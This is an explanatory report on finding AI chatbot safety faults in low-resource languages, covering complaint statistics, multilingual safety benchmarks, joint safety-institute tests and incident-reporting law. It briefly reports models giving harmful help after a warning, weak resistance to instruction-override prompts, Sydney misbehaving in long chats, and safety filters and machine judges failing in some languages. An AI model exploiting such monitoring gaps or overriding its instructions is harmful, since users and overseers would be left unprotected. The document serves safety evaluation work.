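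In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. The Next Web reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported the earlier rating of "very low". The Next Web describes the higher rating as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. But such disclosures can be evidence about monitoring as well as about models. If an incident was discovered only long after it happened, the lack of reports in the meantime was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed.

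### Mistakes in the opposite direction

Even if the track-record argument is unreliable, silence alone isn't evidence of hidden harm. As long as mistaken complaints are equally common with and without a problem, a problem can't make silence more likely. Silence can therefore lower a 50% probability of a problem or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A lack of complaints in Hausa may be a reason to suspect that complaints aren't getting through, but evidence that Hausa speakers face more problems has to come from elsewhere, such as tests in Hausa.

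Treating the upper bound as an estimate would be just as wrong. A bound of 12% does not mean that the problem occurs in 12% of conversations, or even that it exists. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how this can mislead people in drug safety. Under regulatory guidance, when a side effect appears only in reports after a drug's release, companies should assign it a frequency category by applying the rule of three to the number of patients in their trials, rather than by using the reporting rate. A side effect that nobody saw in a small trial can therefore end up in a higher category than its true frequency warrants. Ranking languages by their upper bounds would make a chatbot's least-used languages look the most dangerous for the same reason.

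Mengesha and colleagues say that one of the main problems with raw incident counts is that people treat sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. They recommend giving no estimate, and reporting that abstention as a finding, if experts' plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100. Abstaining would often be right for a small language with no reports and no tests, because occurrence rates of one in a million and one in a hundred would both fit the record.

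A high number of reports can also mislead. Suppose two groups have each held 10 million conversations. The first has a q of 0.008 and sends 40 recognised reports of a problem, while the second has a q of 0.00025 and sends five. Dividing the reports by nq gives an occurrence rate of 0.05% in the first group and 0.2% in the second, so the group with one-eighth as many reports has the problem four times as often. Five reports are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the second group runs from about 0.06% to 0.47%. But even the bottom of that interval is slightly above the estimate for the first group.

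A developer that compared only the counts would concentrate on the first group and might withdraw the product there. Those users would then lose access partly because they were good at reporting faults. It would be just as wrong to assume that the group with fewer reports is always worse off. If the second group's q were also 0.008, its five reports would imply a rate of about 0.006%, one-eighth of the first group's.

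Comparing a group with itself over time avoids some of this difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel out when researchers compare two periods using the same methods. If recognised reports in Hausa rise from four to eight per million conversations after an update, and q has stayed the same, the best estimate is that the problem has become twice as common, even if q is unknown. The comparison fails if q also changed. If the developer hired its first Hausa-speaking reviewer in the month of the update, the extra reports could be due to the reviewer, and the model might be no worse than before.

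## Finding problems where few users report them

A lack of complaints from a small group of users is weak evidence that a model works well for them, so a developer that wants to know has to look for problems itself. It can test the model in their language, examine their conversations, and check whether their complaints reach it. All of these methods need people who know the language, and so far most of this work has been in English.

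### Who tests in which languages

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched five years of papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". Of the nearly 300 papers they found, 72% concerned the safety of language models. Among these, papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English.

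The gap has widened partly because the whole field has grown. The search also covered only one association's papers, but the researchers chose that association because they expected its papers to cover the widest range of languages, so the gap is probably no smaller elsewhere.

Papers on smaller languages tend to cover many at once. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study like that can show that a model refuses less often in Afrikaans, but it is unlikely to find a particular word that the model gets wrong. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers could easily assume the results apply to other languages too.

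Developers' own reports had a similar gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail). The count dates from May 2025, and newer models may do better.

There are also few safety tests for low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, or standard sets of test items. Low-resource languages are the main focus of nine of the ten benchmarks that measure general abilities, such as reasoning, but only seven of the 27 that measure safety. Researchers therefore know how to collect test material in these languages, but have rarely done so for safety. The languages of Central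 Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, are almost absent. Lemofouet and colleagues add that earlier reviews put African languages into a general "low-resource" category, which makes it hard to see what anyone has tested in Hausa or Amharic.

Even when a developer tests many languages, the way it summarises the results can change which model looks safest. Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores for four older models in up to ten languages and reported each model's lowest score alongside its average. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2 and never fell below 70.1, so it was the better choice for someone who didn't know which language the users would speak. However, a model's lowest score can fall but never rise as a developer adds languages, so a company that tests 80 languages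 may look worse than one that tests five. Publishing every language's score, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, avoids this.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have pooled their language skills for some of this work. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, has run joint tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, counted three published joint tests, beginning with a pilot in November 2024 and ending with one in July 2025, and found no later ones.

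*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The exercise tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Persian, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. They translated the prompts by hand or by machine, though only part of the set for some languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the models. A third model judged every reply, and people from the participating institutes judged the replies in their own languages.

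The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. It dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

| | Conversation test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
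| Items per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average share of acceptable results, by human judgment | 85.1% and 73.7% for the two models | About 46% and 23% for the two models |
| Disagreement between people and machine judges | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |
| Languages with most disagreement | Japanese, Telugu | Telugu, Hindi, Swahili |

In the conversation test, the models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The models were weakest at resisting instruction overrides, where at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. One model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored about 14 points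 lower.

The agent test showed no consistent pattern by language. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of one of the two models. If each language had its own independent set of 156 tasks, two pass rates near 40% would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The institutes used the same 156 tasks in every language, which probably lowers that threshold somewhat.

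Some failures also posed no danger. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such a failure. One model answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time, so a low score in that language could reflect weak Telugu as much as weak safeguards.

The results for machine judges matter most for finding problems in small languages, because developers can't afford to pay people to grade everything. In the conversation test, machine and human judges disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test would need, and the machine judge accepted the reply while the human judge did not. In the agent test,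 the machine judges were more lenient than people in most languages, though stricter in Mandarin, so a developer relying on them alone would usually overestimate its model's safety.

Machine judging that was reliable for a language in one test wasn't always reliable for it in another. People and the machine judge disagreed on no more than 5% of the Swahili replies in the conversation test, yet Swahili was among the three worst languages in the agent test. The two tests used different judges and different tasks, so a developer probably needs to recheck its judge whenever it changes the judge or the task.

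Each exercise tested models at one point in time, and developers replace models every few months, so the tests have to be repeated. That requires computing power and access to the models as well as speakers of the language. Kenya, the network's only African member, analysed the Swahili replies in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in either. Canada, a much richer country, was in a similar position, so national income does not fully explain who runs the tests. The published record does not show whether Kenya or Canada chose these roles, but an institute that depends on Singapore to run its tests can't check a new model in Swahili on the day of its release. The institutes also tested Telugu and Hindi, although the network had no Indian member.

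### Translated tests and tests by native speakers

Translating an English test is cheap and lets researchers put the same request to a model in every language, which makes differences in the replies easier to interpret. But translation errors can create false gaps between languages, and a translated test covers only the harms its English-speaking writers thought of, in the formal language translators tend to use.

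On IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia that Mustafa and Wu describe, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The benchmark also includes seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, that two widely used Western lists omit. Another benchmark consists of 3,000 moral scenarios written by 30 Bengali speakers. Its subjects include good manners during power cuts, which a test translated from American English would be unlikely to cover.

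The 27 safety benchmarks are particularly weak on everyday speech. Eighteen cover only the standard written form of a language, ignoring dialects and mixed speech such as Hindi with English. This scoring involves some judgment. Two raters who separately scored 12 of the benchmarks gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, and dialect coverage was among the items they agreed on least.

ChatGPT gave unsafe replies in 53% of cases on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built partly around Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language tests. The difference could come mostly from how difficult the tests were, because the other two used simpler and less devious prompts. This weakens the comparison as evidence for Mustafa and Wu's interpretation that models can pass translated tests and still fail on local values.

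Machine translation can also fail because the translating model may refuse to translate a harmful request. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reports that 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed in two of its test sets. Some were probably refusals and others were incomplete conversations. Repeated attempts fixed all but four. If researchers had dropped the failures without saying so, the most harmful requests might have disappeared from the test, and the tested model would have looked safer in those languages. Later checks of the whole collection found that 1.2% of the items examined were still in English, although they had passed the format checks.

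Human revision helps a great deal. One project combined machine translation with rewriting and human correction, and cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Human judges have to consider local law as well as wording. In the joint conversation test, Canada assessed the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test copyright violation concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt involved no violation for the model to refuse.

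Prompts written by native speakers have biases too. About two-thirds of the 110 people who wrote prompts for an Arabic benchmark came from Egypt, so the benchmark may miss faults that appear only in Moroccan Arabic. A sensible compromise is to use a shared set of carefully translated items to compare languages, plus a smaller set written by native speakers to find local faults.

Open-ended searches can supplement both. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*, more than 350 people in nine countries took part in a red-teaming challenge in late 2024, looking for stereotypes in four models in English and regional languages. Participants can follow up on anything odd they notice, which a fixed test doesn't allow. But because they choose where to look, the number of faults they find doesn't show how often ordinary users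 would encounter those faults.

### Analysing real conversations

Tests show how a model responds to testers, so a developer has to examine users' conversations to learn what happens to them. It can do some of this without having staff read the conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and staff see only the groups and their sizes, which they can break down by language. Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of Claude's values in 20 languages also used a model to label conversations.

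This method can find faults that no user noticed, but it depends on how well the analysing model works in the language. A model that misreads Amharic may describe a dangerous answer as ordinary medical advice. If the same model gave the answer, it may repeat its own mistake, for example by treating a wrong word for "antibiotics" as correct.

The next table uses invented figures to show how this could distort a comparison between two languages. Each language has 100,000 conversations and the same true rate of faults.

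| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a fault | 100 | 100 |
| Share of faults the analysing model catches | 80% | 20% |
| Share of sound conversations it flags by mistake | 0.1% | 1% |
| Faults correctly flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 999 |
| Total flags | 180 | 1,019 |

Staff who saw only the totals would think the other language had almost six times as many faults as English. If the share of mistaken flags were 0.1% in both languages, the other language would have only 120 flags and look safer than English. The totals can therefore overstate or understate the other language's faults.

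Real safety filters have differed between languages by more than this. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark from Singapore that scored filters by F1, a measure that combines how many harmful texts a filter catches with how many of its flags are correct. A filter called WildGuard scored 78.9% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. If all its Tamil flags were correct, it caught only about 1.2% of the harmful texts. WildGuard's makers had evaluated it only in English, so its poor Tamil score is not very surprising. But Amazon's commercial filter fell from 66.5% in Singlish to 0.06% in Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of digital text.

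In one experiment, filters that look for statistically unusual text blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. If used for monitoring, they would raise so many false alarms that any real faults would be hard to find.

Automatic detection can work well even in a language with little text. In a competition to detect hate speech, the best system did slightly better in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, than in English. The organisers partly credit the quality of the Bodo data, whose annotators agreed unusually often. A modest amount of carefully labelled text may therefore improve monitoring considerably.

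Privacy rules can also hide faults in small languages. To protect individuals, a developer might show staff only groups of at least 50 conversations. A fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations would form a group of about 1,000 in a sample of a million English conversations, but only about five in a sample of 5,000 from a small language, so staff wouldn't see it. A lower threshold would reveal more faults but protect users less, which matters in a small community where people might recognise one another. Asking users for permission to read their conversations avoids the threshold, though those who agree may differ from those who don't.

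### What 3,000 conversations can show

People who know the language can review a random sample of conversations. If they find no fault in 3,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the share with a fault. This assumes that they would recognise every fault and that the conversations are independent, so the sample shouldn't contain hundreds from the same few users.

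An absence of complaints provides the same assurance, but much more slowly. With the small language's invented reporting probability of 0.00125, a developer would need 2.4 million conversations without a complaint to reach a bound of 0.1%. At 20,000 conversations a day, that would take four months.

The work is fairly cheap. Reviewing 3,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 100 hours. One of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its texts into 28 languages. At those rates, a review would cost between $1,900 and $5,400 per language, or at most about $430,000 for 80 languages. Conversations that need specialist knowledge would cost more, since a translator may not know whether a dose is right.

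Reviewers will miss some faults, and the developer can estimate how many by mixing in conversations with known faults. If reviewers spot 45 of 60, they recognise about 75% of faults, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.13%. The planted faults should include some that reviewers would notice only by comparing the answer with an English one, such as a missing warning. To catch those, reviewers can also ask the model the user's question in English and compare the two answers.

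Random reading is much less useful for rare faults. Bounding a fault's rate at one in a million would mean reading 3 million conversations, which would take 100,000 hours. Random reading also works poorly for faults confined to an uncommon kind of conversation. Microsoft's Sydney, for example, misbehaved mainly in long exchanges. If 1% of conversations are long, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and finding no faults in those 30 leaves a bound of nearly 10% for long conversations. Finding none in 300 long conversations would lower the bound to 1% with a tenth as many conversations, though each would take longer to read. Developers therefore do better to sample some conversations at random and choose others for their length or subject.

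### Complaint channels and test complaints

Even with regular reviews, developers need complaints to find rare faults, because users collectively see every conversation. Developers can use machine translation for a first reading of complaints in Hausa, as long as a Hausa speaker can check the originals. They should also ask a few Hausa speakers to try the complaint form before release. A similar test with Pashto speakers might have caught the inaccurate Pashto labels on Facebook's form.

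To find out whether a channel works, the developer can send test complaints through it and count how many reach the right team. This measures one part of the reporting probability, which can be split in two:

q = a × b

Here a is the chance that a fault leads a user to submit a usable complaint, and b is the chance that the complaint then reaches someone who recognises the problem. Test complaints measure b but not a, because the testers already know about the fault and have agreed to report it. Since a can't be more than 1, b is still an upper limit on q.

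Suppose testers send 40 complaints in English and 40 in Hausa, and 36 of the English complaints and 10 of the Hausa ones reach the right team. The estimates of b are then 90% and 25%. Forty complaints per language are enough to show a large difference, even though the 95% interval for Hausa runs from about 13% to 41%. If one affected user in 200 complains in either language, q is 0.45% for English and about 0.13% for Hausa. Hiring a Hausa reader might raise b to the English level, and a second round of test complaints would show whether it had.

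The reliability of the result depends on how closely the test complaints resemble real ones. Native speakers should write them as ordinary users do, with spelling mistakes and missing details, and send them through every channel users have, including feedback buttons and public forums. Support staff should know that such tests take place but not which complaints are tests. Each complaint should describe a fault the developer has already fixed, so engineers don't waste days on an invented one. The developer has to remove the tests from its complaint statistics afterwards.

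Recording when each complaint reaches each desk would show where delays occur between the first report and recognition of the problem. Outsiders can also run part of the test by checking whether the replies show that someone understood the complaint. The response to the Indian user's complaint about Sydney in 2022 would have failed even this simple version, although the complaint was in English, because the support agent had to ask which product it concerned.

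### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has two rules for reporting serious incidents. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, Article 73 requires companies that provide or use AI systems in areas the Act classes as high-risk to report to national authorities. Article 55, which is more relevant to large chatbots, requires providers of general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office. No one has to combine or publish these reports, so outsiders may be unable to count incidents by language even if the authorities can.

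The Act and its code of practice also require companies to monitor their products after release, under Article 72 for high-risk systems and Measure 3.5 of the code for general-purpose models. Both call for companies to collect and analyse relevant data, but neither specifies how to analyse it. Mengesha and colleagues mention no requirement to report results by language when they describe these rules. Without a prescribed method, a developer could probably meet the duty with one figure for all its users.

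The laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure of the reports either, and they set a far higher threshold for harm. If a chatbot told a Tigrinya speaker the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient died, the death might count as a serious incident in Sweden but probably not in California.

Voluntary commitments deal with language more directly. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies endorsed two, the second of which concerns evaluation across languages and cultures. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind. It is not binding, and a developer could honour it with a translated test that misses most local harms, so its value will depend on which tests companies run and how much they publish.

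The first commitment could help with a different problem, the lack of public figures on use. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. However, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* says the purpose is to provide evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. Statistics on those subjects wouldn't show how many conversations take place in Hausa. If companies also published yearly counts of conversations by language and country, researchers could tell whether a language with no reported problems was used in 10,000 conversations or 10 million.
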